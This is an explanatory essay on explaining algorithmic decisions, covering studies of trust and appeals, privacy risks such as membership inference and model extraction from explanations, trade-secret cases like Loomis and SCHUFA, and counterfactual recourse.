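A warning can change people's decisions without telling them anything true about the AI. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people without legal expertise to decide parole cases. Their decisions were less biased by sex and ethnicity when they saw AI recommendations and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias than when they decided alone, even though the researchers had generated the bias figures at random. The charts may have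 worked by reminding people to think about bias, but decisions were only marginally fairer with them than with balanced AI recommendations alone. Participants agreed with the AI about as often with the charts (56.6%) as without them (58.9%).

The most promising approach may be to give the person and the AI different parts of the decision. The bank could let its formula calculate the score, while the officer checks the payment records and considers things the formula can't, such as a stay in hospital. In the 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, and in 2024 they had found just three experiments that assigned the parts in advance.

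### Trust and appeals

Explanations also affect the people a decision is about. On 10 November 2026, University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin announced a study in which 859 British adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. The press release, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, gives the results on seven-point scales:

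| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. This fits the argument that giving reasons shows respect. Fewer hopeless appeals would also benefit courts.

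But fewer appeals are good only if the rulings were right. Suppose 100 people lose their cases and 10 of the rulings are wrong. Without explanations, 60 people appeal, including 6 of the 10 who should have won. If explanations deter a third of them regardless of merit, the courts hear 18 fewer appeals against correct rulings, but two more people are left with a wrong ruling. A good explanation would discourage appeals against correct rulings and encourage appeals against wrong ones. The published figures don't separate the two kinds of appeal.

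A general description of how an AI works contains nothing about the person's own case, so nobody could have used it to judge whether the ruling was right. Yet it reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as the account of how the AI reached its recommendation did. This extra trust may be reasonable if the system is accurate, but otherwise the description could do real harm.

*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* points out that appeals also treat people as able to argue their own case, in addition to correcting errors. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, which reports earlier experiments by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, people thought AI judges were fairer, relative to human judges, if the AI's decisions were easier to interpret or if it gave them a hearing. The advantage people saw in human judges seemed to come more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about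 whether an AI would let them have their say. People may therefore take an explanation as evidence that a ruling is accurate, as officials do.

Evidence from real cases is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of research on AI in the justice system, found no study of how an AI-assisted process in the UK had affected a person whose case went through it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's *Man and Machine* (2026) describes the wider research on AI in bail, sentencing and parole decisions as fragmented.

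### Explaining what the official did

When a person uses a system's output to make a decision, explaining the output explains only part of the decision. Suppose the bank's system recommends refusing our applicant because she scored 50, and a loan officer confirms the refusal. A SHAP chart can explain the score, but it would be the same whether the officer had wanted to lend until she saw the score, confirmed the refusal without opening the file, or refused because of something else in the file. If the officer never opened the file, the applicant should demand a proper review, but if the officer relied on something else in it, correcting the score won't help.

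The bank could find out more by recording the officer's own judgement before she sees the score. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* used this kind of design, comparing the decisions of 50 American doctors before and after they received advice from an AI. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a measure called the weight of advice:

weight = |final judgement − first judgement| / |advice − first judgement|

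If the officer first gives the applicant 62 points, then sees the system's score of 50 and settles on 53, she has moved 9 of the 12 points towards the system, so the weight is 0.75. The bank lends to anyone with at least 60 points, so she would have granted the loan without the system. An honest letter would tell the applicant that the officer had favoured the loan until she saw the system's score. Article 86 of the AI Act seems to call for this sort of information about a system's role.

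The measure is undefined if the officer's first judgement matches the system's. In that case the score didn't change the outcome, though it may have kept her from having second thoughts. The measure also doesn't show why she changed her judgement, and her own account may be wrong, since people are often mistaken about what caused their decisions.

A loan officer's first judgement may not stay independent for long either. In a pilot study, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who had seen the simple model's weights gave estimates closer to its predictions, even before seeing those predictions. They had probably learned the weights from earlier apartments. After a year with the bank's formula, a loan officer may well mentally deduct eight points for a missed payment before she looks at the score.

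## Can an explanation reveal other people's data?

If the bank explained the refusal by comparing the applicant with her colleague, who got a loan after nine years in his job, she would also learn that he had missed a payment. The bank can make the same point without mentioning him by telling her that eight years in her own job would have been enough.

These two explanations raise different privacy problems. An account of how the bank used the applicant's own data contains facts about the formula and facts about her, which she has a right to see anyway, but it rarely exposes anyone else's data. An explanation that shows comparable cases gives her part of another person's file. In *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 57 studies, Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025) put real and invented examples in a single category. They note that examples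 are easy to understand but can breach privacy when they reveal records.

### Explanations that show real cases

Suppose the bank's software explains a refusal by showing the applicant the most similar customer who got a loan, a 41-year-old vet from her town who earns €43,000 and has missed one payment. The record has no name, but a small town may have only one vet of that age. If the applicant already knows the vet's age and job, she could identify the vet and learn about the income and the missed payment. Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022) call this an explanation linkage attack in *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations*.

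Other methods show the past cases that most influenced an output. The software retrains the model without a given record and checks how much the output changes. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, asked for explanations of people whose records were in the training data, and counted how often a person's own record came back. When it does, an attacker knows for certain that the person was in the data. Each model had learned from 2,000 records:

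| Share of people whose own record came back | Top case shown | Top five shown | Top ten shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 10% | 21% | 28% |
| Diabetes patients | 33% | 63% | 75% |
| Diabetes patients aged 0–10 | 61% | 100% | 100% |

Unusual people tend to influence a model more, so explanations reveal them more often. The young children made up 0.2% of the patients, or about four in each training set. The pattern for ethnic minorities was less consistent. In the census data, the top case exposed 21% of Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, 9% of black people and 10% of white people.

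Shokri and colleagues also tried to recover whole data sets by choosing queries to avoid records they had already found. They recovered 1,790 of 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, but less than 5% of the census and patient records. The attack works best when each record contains many numbers, as pictures do.

Counterfactual software can also return a real record by accident. A method called NICE finds the most similar person who got the other result and copies that person's values into the applicant's record, a few at a time, until the decision changes. If it has to copy every value that differs, the applicant sees that person's record. Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, compared such counterfactuals with the training data. On the COMPAS data about defendants, which has eight facts per person, a NICE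 counterfactual matched three training records on average. On home credit data, which has 23, it hardly ever matched any. Two methods that only adjust the applicant's own values hardly ever produced a match on any of the data sets. A match doesn't always expose someone, because a counterfactual that matches three defendants doesn't single out any of them.

### Working out who was in the training data

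Even an explanation that doesn't show anyone's record can help an attacker find out whether a particular person's record was used to train the model. Researchers call this membership inference. The attacker usually has the person's record already, so he learns only that it was in the training data. That is harmful if being in the data set reveals something sensitive, for instance if the model was trained only on patients of an addiction clinic.

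The attack relies on models fitting their training data too closely. Training tends to push the boundary between "yes" and "no" away from the cases the model learns from. The model's predictions for these cases are then more confident, and small changes to the cases affect the output less. A gradient lists these effects, so its entries tend to be smaller and more alike for a person in the training data. Shokri and colleagues guessed that someone was in the data if the entries varied little. Half of the people they tested were in the data, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

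| Data | Facts per record | Model's accuracy on training cases | Accuracy on new cases | Did the attack beat guessing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping histories | 600 | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| Diabetes patients | 127 | 64% | 61% | No |
| Census records | 14 | 85% | 85% | No |

The attack worked where the model performed much better on its training data than on new cases. LIME explanations didn't help the attackers, but that test was smaller, and the shopping model's gradients didn't help in it either. The explanations also didn't help an attacker who could already see the size of the model's error for each person.

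Counterfactuals can also hint at who was in the training data. If training cases lie further from the decision boundary, these people need a bigger change to get a different result. Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, used the size of this change to guess who was in the data, with only one counterfactual per person. In a stronger version of the attack, they also trained their own models on similar data without the person, to estimate how big a change to expect if the person wasn't in the original data.

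On census and diabetes data, the attacks were hardly better than guessing. On home credit data, the best attack had an AUC of 0.679, where 0.5 is guessing. It identified 5.1% of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. If an attacker had a list of 1,000 people who were in the data and 1,000 who weren't, he would flag 51 of the first group and 10 of the second, so about 84% of the people he flagged would have been in the data. If the list had 9,000 people who weren't in the data instead, he would wrongly flag 90, and the share would fall to 36%.

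This result came from software that generates realistic records. Its counterfactuals tended to be *closer* for people in the training data, so the researchers had to reverse their rule. An attacker who didn't know to reverse it would have done worse than chance.

Babaei and colleagues showed in 2026 that an attacker may not need access to the model. Their attack used only counterfactuals that other people had received and 500 records of similar people. On the COMPAS data, it had an AUC of 0.60 to 0.69, depending on the counterfactual method. On three larger data sets, the AUC never exceeded 0.54. They conclude that realistic counterfactuals are riskier, but the highest COMPAS figure came from a method that doesn't return real records. Because the AUC is an average, it can also be low when some people's data leaks badly. It was only 0.509 when the software returned real census records, even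 though this published some people's data in full.

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, compared 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, including attempts to copy a model. They found no type of explanation that is always unsafe and no protection that always works. Adding counterfactuals to one attack on brainwave data, for example, raised its accuracy from 58% to 77%. But many studies improve the attack in other ways at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the explanations contribute. There is little research on explanations from language models. *Explanations Leak* (2026) warns that such leaks make the model itself more likely to count as personal data under the GDPR.

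### When someone else reads the explanation

An explanation of the applicant's own case can reveal her personal data if someone unauthorized obtains it. Her SHAP chart shows −4 for each of the three inputs, and anyone who knows the formula and the averages can reverse the calculation. Income counts one point per thousand euros and the average is €36,000, so she earns €32,000. The same method reveals that she missed one payment and has been in her job for three years.

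Real attackers may not need the formula. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack on explanations from Google, Microsoft and IBM services. The attackers submitted records of their own to learn how SHAP values relate to the inputs, then estimated another person's inputs from that person's SHAP report. This works whether or not the person was in the training data. In another study, explanations helped attackers infer people's race or sex even when the model didn't use either. The bank should therefore protect a SHAP chart as carefully as a payslip.

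### Adding noise

Averages can also reveal a person's data. Suppose the average income of the bank's 1,000 applicants is €36,000, and adding one more applicant raises it to €36,024. Anyone who sees both figures can work out that the new applicant earns about €60,000.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise, which limits how much anyone can learn about a single record. Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, apply it to explanations. Take two data sets that are identical except that one of them lacks a certain person's record. For any set S of possible explanations, a differentially private method guarantees that

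Pr[explanation in S, with the record] ≤ e^ε × Pr[explanation in S, without the record] + δ

and the same with the two data sets swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection, and δ is a small extra allowance, which we can set to zero here. With ε = 0.1, one person's record can make any given explanation at most about 11% more likely.

To protect the average income, the bank could count incomes above €100,000 as €100,000. One person among 1,000 can then change the average by at most €100, and the bank needs noise with a typical size of €100 / ε. Pawelczyk and colleagues give a limit on what an attacker can achieve against a counterfactual method with this guarantee, and the same reasoning applies to the average:

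success rate ≤ 1/2 + (1 − e^(−ε)) / 2

The success rate here is the average of the attacker's accuracy on people who were in the data and on people who weren't. The applicant's true share for income is −4, so the noise would affect her explanation as follows:

| ε | Highest possible success rate | Typical error in her income share, 1,000 records | Typical error, 100 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.6% | 0.1 | 1 |
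| 0.1 | 54.8% | 1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 10 | 100 |

With 1,000 records and ε = 0.1, she might see −3 or −5, which is close enough for most purposes. With only 100 records, she might see +6 and wrongly think her income had helped her.

Patel and colleagues proved a similar result for explanations that, like LIME, fit a weighted sum around one case. The expected loss of quality is at most proportional to

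√n × log m / (m × ε)

where n is the number of inputs and m the number of records behind the explanation. Halving ε doubles this limit, while more records reduce it. Good privacy is therefore cheapest for organisations with a lot of data. Each new noisy explanation also uses up some of the protection, because an attacker can combine several of them. The bank could avoid this by adding noise to its averages once and using the same figures in every letter. Patel and colleagues save some of the cost in a similar way, by reusing earlier explanations for similar cases.

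Experiments suggest that moderate noise is often tolerable. In *HXAI* (2026), the most important inputs in SHAP charts remained recognisable at an ε of about 1, but with one method their ranking became unstable as the noise increased. *Towards Explainable Federated Learning* (2026) used a very strict ε of 0.01, at which one measure spread importance over all the inputs, while SHAP values changed much less.

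Developers can also add noise while they train the model. An explanation that depends only on such a model can't weaken the guarantee for the training data. But SHAP also uses a comparison group, whose records need separate protection. The guarantee also doesn't cover the person who receives the explanation. The noise may make the model less accurate, and Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that it could shift the model's decision boundary so that rejected people have to change more to be accepted.

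Simpler measures than differential privacy may keep explanations more useful. *DeepLeak* (Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) reports that limiting extreme values, hiding some details and adding noise reduced membership leaks from explanations of images by 46.5% to 95%. The explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. But these measures lack the guarantee of differential privacy, so a new attack might get around them.

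### Grouped examples, invented examples and query limits

Instead of showing the vet, the bank could describe a group of customers. An example is *k*-anonymous if at least *k* people fit it. The bank might tell the applicant that customers with her record who earn €40,000 to €50,000 get loans. But this is partly wrong, because at €41,000 she would score 59 and the bank would refuse her again. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) found this problem even with groups of two. Grouping usually protected sensitive facts better, but it made the counterfactuals much less valid, and one type of attack still often succeeded. Grouping also can't hide a secret that everyone in the group shares, such as a missed payment. Goethals and colleagues found that grouping only the explanations gives better results than grouping the whole data set.

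Using invented examples avoids showing anyone's file. For the loan formula, the bank can change the applicant's own numbers and recalculate the score. Software that learns from real records to generate realistic people is riskier, because it may produce near-copies of those records.

Limiting queries helps against attacks that need many of them. Shokri and colleagues used about 2,000 queries for each picture they recovered, which a bank would notice. But the attack by Pawelczyk and colleagues needs only one counterfactual per person, and Babaei and colleagues didn't query the model at all. An attacker can also spread queries over several accounts. Refusing to give explanations isn't a complete defence either, since some attackers can build their own from the model's outputs.

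### Where the conflict is real

The bank's letter to the applicant reveals almost nothing about other customers. It contains her three facts, the formula and the cut-off, none of which is another customer's data. Even if a computer had learned the formula's four numbers from thousands of past loans, each borrower would have had very little influence on them. Privacy is therefore a poor reason to withhold the letter. The risk of exposing other customers' data would be greater if a small lender trained a large neural network on hundreds of facts about a few hundred customers and sent out detailed gradients.

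The conflict is hardest to avoid when an explanation relies on real cases. With Miftachov and colleagues' method, for instance, the bank could explain an output fully only by showing the applicant the past borrowers whose results the model averaged. A doctor may also want to compare a scan with earlier patients' scans, and an invented scan would be less convincing. A hospital can let its own doctors see the earlier scans under the usual confidentiality rules, but it can't simply pass them on to the patient.

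Checking an explanation can also require other people's data. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the expert wanted CK to receive a list of other people's scores. The list alone would expose little, but CK could test the rule properly only with the facts behind each score, and these could identify people. If a firm objects for this reason, a regulator or court decides how much the person may see, as it does with trade secrets.

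## Can a company explain a decision and keep its model secret?

Dun & Bradstreet refused to tell CK more about her credit score because it wanted to protect its own method, not other people's data. Companies that resist explaining a model usually argue that they have invested in it, that competitors would copy it, or that people would game the rules if they knew them.

A company's worry about copying is reasonable if its model is better than its rivals' and easy to imitate. Nannini notes in *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* that firms have strong incentives to limit disclosures that could compromise valuable algorithms and data. But a firm's competitive advantage often comes from something other than its formula, such as its data. The German credit agency SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026),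 a report by the consumer organisation vzbv. A rival with SCHUFA's formula but none of its data couldn't score anybody. Secrecy can also hide that a model has little worth copying. Researchers matched the accuracy of COMPAS, the risk tool that American courts use, with a model that needs only two facts about a defendant.

### When is gaming a problem?

Suppose half of a bank's customers have an email address that contains their name, and 4% of them default, compared with 8% of the others. The bank therefore adds five points to an applicant's score for such an address. If everyone learns the rule, they will all have such an address within weeks. The default rate among people with one will then be 6%, the same as for customers in general, so the five points will no longer help the bank predict who will default. Until then, the rule mainly hurts applicants who haven't heard of it.

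The bank's real formula is harder to game. A customer who learns that a missed payment lowers her score by eight points may start paying on time, which is what the bank wants. She could exaggerate her income, but people already guess that income matters, and asking for payslips protects the bank better than secrecy does. It is less clear whether the bank benefits if she knows that years in a job count. If a steady job makes people more likely to repay, the bank benefits when she stays in hers, but if long service is only a sign of a cautious character, she gets the points without becoming a safer borrower.

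The bank therefore has to know what *causes* people to repay before it can tell gaming from improvement. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt made this argument formally in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020). A model that only finds patterns in past loans doesn't contain this causal knowledge. The easiest inputs to game, like the email address, also tend to be the hardest to justify to a rejected applicant.

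The strongest argument for secrecy comes from fraud detection. Someone who knows that renting several lock-up garages looks suspicious can rent them in a cousin's name, which does nothing to reduce fraud. The Dutch government made this argument for keeping SyRI secret. It is a reason to keep the warning signs from the public, but not from a judge. The argument is also weak when the inputs are facts about the past. A defendant who learns how COMPAS works can't undo his arrests, although he could lie in the interview that supplies some of the inputs.

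### Why trade secrets?

EU law, as quoted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), protects information as a trade secret if people in the field don't generally know it and can't easily get it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Trade secrets are more useful than other kinds of intellectual property for resisting disclosure. An inventor who wants a patent has to publish how the invention works, and neither European nor American law grants patents on bare mathematical methods. Copyright covers the text of a program but not the method behind it, so if a program deducts eight points for a missed payment, a rival could write new code that does the same. A trade secret needs no registration, has no expiry date, and can cover weights and data as well as code.

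Trade secret protection ends once the information is public. If a bank sends its formula to an applicant who is free to post it online, the bank probably can't make it secret again. This gives firms a reason to fight even small disclosures. The law also generally allows people to work out a secret by studying something they obtained lawfully, unless they have agreed not to.

### A secret score at sentencing

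Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing from the police and driving someone else's car without permission. The report prepared for his sentencing contained COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending. It also warned that such scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge nevertheless cited the risk assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

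The developer of COMPAS calls its algorithm a trade secret and won't disclose it, according to *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), a summary of the case. Loomis argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information, because he couldn't check the score. His expert witness testified that the court didn't know whether COMPAS had compared him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

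In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously upheld Loomis's sentence. It held that courts may consider COMPAS scores within certain limits, and that the score was not decisive here because the judge had other grounds and had said he would have imposed the same sentence without it. The justices also noted that Loomis could check his own answers and his criminal record for mistakes. They required courts to receive a list of warnings with the scores. According to the eDiscovery Daily Blog, the first warning is that the developer has used secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs its factors. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

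Being able to check the inputs helps somewhat. If COMPAS had counted another man's arrest, Loomis could have objected. But he couldn't find out whether the arrest had affected his score, or whether the software had calculated the score correctly. Judges learn from the warning that they don't know the weights, but they must still decide how much to rely on the score. It is also hard to verify that a score was not decisive, because people are often wrong about what influenced them.

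### The Houston teachers

A federal court in Texas took a stricter view in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The district rated its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system from the software company SAS that estimates how much each teacher improves pupils' test results. It used low scores as grounds for ending teachers' contracts. SAS kept its equations and source code secret, and the district did not check the scores it received. If a teacher found a mistake, the district wouldn't simply correct it, because that meant rerunning the analysis for everyone and might change other teachers' scores.

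The judge, Stephen Smith, refused to throw out the teachers' claim that they had been denied due process. He also didn't want to force SAS to reveal its code. He wrote that if a public body's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the right remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret alone. The district settled a few months later, so no court gave a final ruling. As part of the settlement, it agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

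Smith's approach separates a company's right to keep its model secret from the government's right to rely on that model. SAS could keep its code secret, but a public employer that wanted to fire people had to use something it could explain. The Hague court reached a similar result when it struck down the SyRI rules without ordering the state to publish the model. In the United States, this solution applies only to governments, because constitutional due process doesn't bind private lenders or employers. Loomis's claim was also harder to win than the teachers', because his score was one factor among several.

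### No automatic exception in the EU

As a rule, Austrian law used to deny people access to their data if access would compromise a company's trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled in CK's case that the GDPR doesn't allow this. Instead, the regulator or court that receives the disputed information has to weigh the firm's interests against the person's. The GDPR's preamble already said that trade secrets matter but should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information".

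Firms risk fairly little by giving information to a regulator, because the GDPR binds the regulator's staff to professional secrecy even after they leave. The procedure for doing so is less clear. According to a commentary on Mondaq, disputes are likely about when and how firms should consult the authorities, and regulators will probably have more work. If thousands of applicants ask for explanations, someone may have to weigh trade secrecy against the right to an explanation many times, presumably with similar results for everyone scored by the same model.

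### The SCHUFA judgments

German courts had long been more protective of scoring formulas. In 2014, the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, treated SCHUFA's formula, its weights and the way it formed comparison groups as trade secrets (Blasek, 2025). A court in Bayreuth still cited that ruling in April 2025 (LG Bayreuth, 2025).

On 21 October 2026, the Federal Court of Justice decided four cases brought by people who wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated their scores. The claimant in case I ZR 227/25 had received a letter in 2023 with a table of scores that SCHUFA had sent to companies over the previous year. Pfitzer (2026) reports in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* that the estimated probabilities of payment ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% for enquiries from the same bank, and that the letter didn't explain why. The letter rated types of data, such as past payment problems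 and the length of his credit history, on a scale from "++" to "–".

A court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to reveal the weights of the criteria that influenced the score "most strongly" and to explain how meaningful the score was. SCHUFA won its appeal, and the four cases went back to Dresden. The federal judges found the order too vague and said the Dresden court should have checked whether a score had significantly affected each person. A score has that effect only if a company relied heavily on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract.

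SCHUFA still lost on the main question of secrecy. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the full judgments reject the company's general claim that explaining how it weighs data would reveal a protected algorithm. Where a score was decisive, SCHUFA has to explain how it arrived at the rating for each type of data and how it weighs the types against each other. It must also address obviously puzzling results, such as very different scores for the same person. The limits on detail set in CK's case still apply, and the GDPR doesn't entitle people to an account of how scientifically sound the score is.

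The judges also required less proof that a score was decisive than six regional courts had. Claimants can't see how a bank makes its decisions, so they only have to show that SCHUFA sent it a score and that a refusal or other unfavourable decision followed soon afterwards. The court then presumes that the score was the main reason for the decision, unless SCHUFA can cast doubt on that.

How much detail "weighing" requires is still open. For the loan formula, it might mean saying that a missed payment counts against an applicant as much as four years in the job count in their favor, or only that missed payments count more than years in the job. Nicolas (2026) notes in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that the Dresden court will have to decide this.

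In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), Beata Hubrig, a critic of the judgments, argues that giving people an explanation only after they have been harmed reduces their right to control their data to a tool for limiting damage. The objection is strong for someone who plans to apply for a mortgage next year and wants to fix a problem first. That person may have no right to an explanation of SCHUFA's "base score", which SCHUFA says it calculates only for consumers themselves. But SCHUFA has introduced a new score with twelve listed criteria, which suggests that it can reveal at least this much and stay in business.

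### How many explanations give a model away?

Whether an explanation reveals a trade secret depends partly on how easily outsiders can reconstruct the model from it. Suppose an outsider knows that the bank adds up weighted points for income, missed payments and years in the job, but doesn't know the weights:

| What the bank tells people | Enough to copy the formula |
|---|---|
| Scores only | Four applicants with sufficiently different facts |
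| Score and SHAP values | Two applicants who differ in all three facts |
| Score and gradient | One applicant |

Counterfactuals can be just as revealing. Our applicant learns that she would have exactly reached the cut-off with €10,000 more income, or with five more years in her job, or with one more year and no missed payment. Five years are therefore worth €10,000, so one year is worth €2,000, and having no missed payment is worth the remaining €8,000. She can now predict the bank's decision on anyone, although the bank never told her the model's weights. For a model this simple, a really good explanation amounts to the model itself, so the bank can't give one and keep the model secret.

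Neural networks are harder to copy, but in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2019), Smitha Milli and colleagues showed how to copy a simple one from its gradients. Each hidden unit calculates a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it on if it is positive, or passes on zero otherwise. The gradient stays the same as long as the same units are active. When a unit switches on or off, the gradient jumps by exactly that unit's contribution. An attacker can invent applicants along a straight line between two extremes and locate each jump by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to h × log h, where h is the number of hidden units, and doesn't depend on the number of inputs. In experiments, copying from gradients also took far fewer queries than copying from outputs alone.

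An ordinary applicant couldn't carry out this attack, because she gets only one explanation, of her own case. The attack is a danger when a company gives exact gradients to anyone who submits made-up data.

*Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Pasan Dissanayake and Sanghamitra Dutta, 2024) shows that, under certain assumptions about the shape of the decision boundary and with the closest possible counterfactuals, the expected error of the copy shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/(d−1)), where n is the number of counterfactuals and d the number of inputs. Halving this limit takes twice as many counterfactuals with three inputs and about 700 times as many with 20. Real attacks may need far fewer, since this is only an upper limit on the error, but it shows why a lender whose model has many inputs can send out a good many counterfactuals before a rival learns much.

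Refusing to explain decisions doesn't reliably keep a model secret. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI language models for under $20, using only outputs available to ordinary paying users.

### Showing the model to a court or auditor

The most obvious compromise is to show the model only to people who can be trusted with it. Nannini describes proposals for layered transparency, in which the affected person gets a readable explanation while regulators and experts get deeper access. In disputes about stolen trade secrets, EU law already lets courts restrict documents to a small group that includes at least one person from each side and their lawyers. A similar arrangement would let an applicant's expert test the bank's explanation without the formula becoming public. American courts have sometimes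 ordered similar disclosure, as in *United States v. Ellis*, where a company had to give the defence the code of its DNA analysis software.

The affected person still has to trust the examiner, who may not have the time or skill to find a problem. According to Blasek's summary, SCHUFA had outside experts assess its scoring and disclosed it to the supervisory authority. Neither step helped the man whose probability of payment varied tenfold for no stated reason. An auditor who approves a model in January also can't tell whether the bank is still using it in June.

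### Reasons without weights, and fewer queries

The bank could instead name the factors that counted and leave out the numbers, as American lenders do. A rival would learn little from "income, missed payments, length of employment", but our applicant couldn't use that list to check the sum. If the bank had accidentally deducted 16 points for her one missed payment, the letter would be the same. Rough weights, such as "a missed payment counts about as much as four years in the job", would let her notice large mistakes but would reveal a moderate amount about the model.

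Limiting the number of explanations works best for complex models. The bank could explain only real decisions, one per application, and refuse to answer questions about made-up applicants. Applicants can get around this by pooling the explanations they receive. In 2018, the German OpenSCHUFA campaign collected credit reports from thousands of volunteers to find out how SCHUFA's scoring worked, though it didn't recover the formula. The limits also block honest testing, which is a serious drawback. A researcher who wants to know whether the bank treats women differently has to submit pairs of made-up applications that differ only in sex, which the bank's software can't easily distinguish from an attempt to copy the model. Approved auditors would need an exemption.

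### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

The bank can use cryptography to show that an explanation came from a particular secret model. It first publishes a *commitment*, a short string of characters calculated from the model's weights and a large random number. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and if the bank later changes the weights, they will no longer match it. The weights are so simple that, without the random number, a rival could try small numbers until 1, −8 and 2 produced the published string.

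When the bank refuses the applicant, it adds a *zero-knowledge proof* to the letter, a piece of data that her software can check against the commitment. Except with negligible probability, the proof passes only if the committed model gives 50 for her three facts. It reveals nothing else about the weights. The bank can use the same kind of proof to show that it calculated an explanation correctly. Chhavi Yadav, Evan Laufer and colleagues built such a system for LIME in *ExpProof* (2025) and tested it on neural networks and collections of decision trees. Producing a proof took up to about a minute and a half, and checking it took a fraction of a second.

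Such proofs would stop a bank from inventing a reason, or from showing an auditor a harmless model while using another on customers. The auditor could examine the committed model once, and each applicant could then check that the bank had used that model to score her.

But a correct explanation can still be uninformative. The second bank could prove that its SHAP values were right without revealing the adjustments that make it refuse some of its best applicants. A proof that covers only the model doesn't show that a loan officer followed the model, that the weights are fair, or that the inputs are accurate. If the bank had recorded someone else's missed payment under the applicant's name, the proof would only confirm that it had deducted the eight points correctly.

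## Can an explanation tell a rejected person what to change?

A rejected loan applicant who never doubted that the bank calculated her score correctly has little use for proof that it did. She may just want to know how to get the loan next time. Changing one's circumstances to get a different decision later is called recourse. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, treat recourse as the counterpart of contesting. People who contest a decision argue that it was wrong, while people who seek recourse accept that it was correct and try to change the facts behind it.

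### The nearest change

Wachter and colleagues proposed searching for the smallest change that would alter the outcome. If x stands for the applicant's facts, f(x) for her score and y′ for the score she needs, their software looks for the new facts x′ that minimise

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term penalises missing the target, and d is the distance between the old facts and the new ones. The software keeps raising λ until the score is close enough to the target. For the distance, they suggest

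d(x, x′) = Σ |x(k) − x′(k)| / MAD(k)

where MAD(k) is the median absolute deviation of input k, a measure of how much that input typically varies between people.

Suppose that at our bank this typical variation is €10,000 for income and two years for time in the job. Earning €10,000 more is then a distance of 1 and staying five more years in the job is a distance of 2.5, so the software recommends a higher income. At another lender that uses the same formula, the typical variation is €4,000 and five years. The distances are then 2.5 and 1, so the software recommends staying in the job. But how much other customers' incomes vary is a poor guide to how hard it would be for this applicant to earn more. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) makes this objection.

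The smallest change that would alter a decision may also be impossible to make. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. To get an average prediction, one black student would have needed to score 33.5 in the exam instead of 28, and to be white. This explanation is good evidence of bias, but the student could not use it as advice.

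### Changes a person can make

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, restrict the search to actions that are open to the person. They look for the action a that minimises

cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

Here +1 means approval, and A(x) is the set of changes that someone with the facts x can make. It excludes changes such as getting younger, losing a doctorate or having a fractional number of credit cards. For models that add up weighted inputs, their software finds the easiest action that leads to approval or proves that none exists. In their experiments this took less than a tenth of a second.

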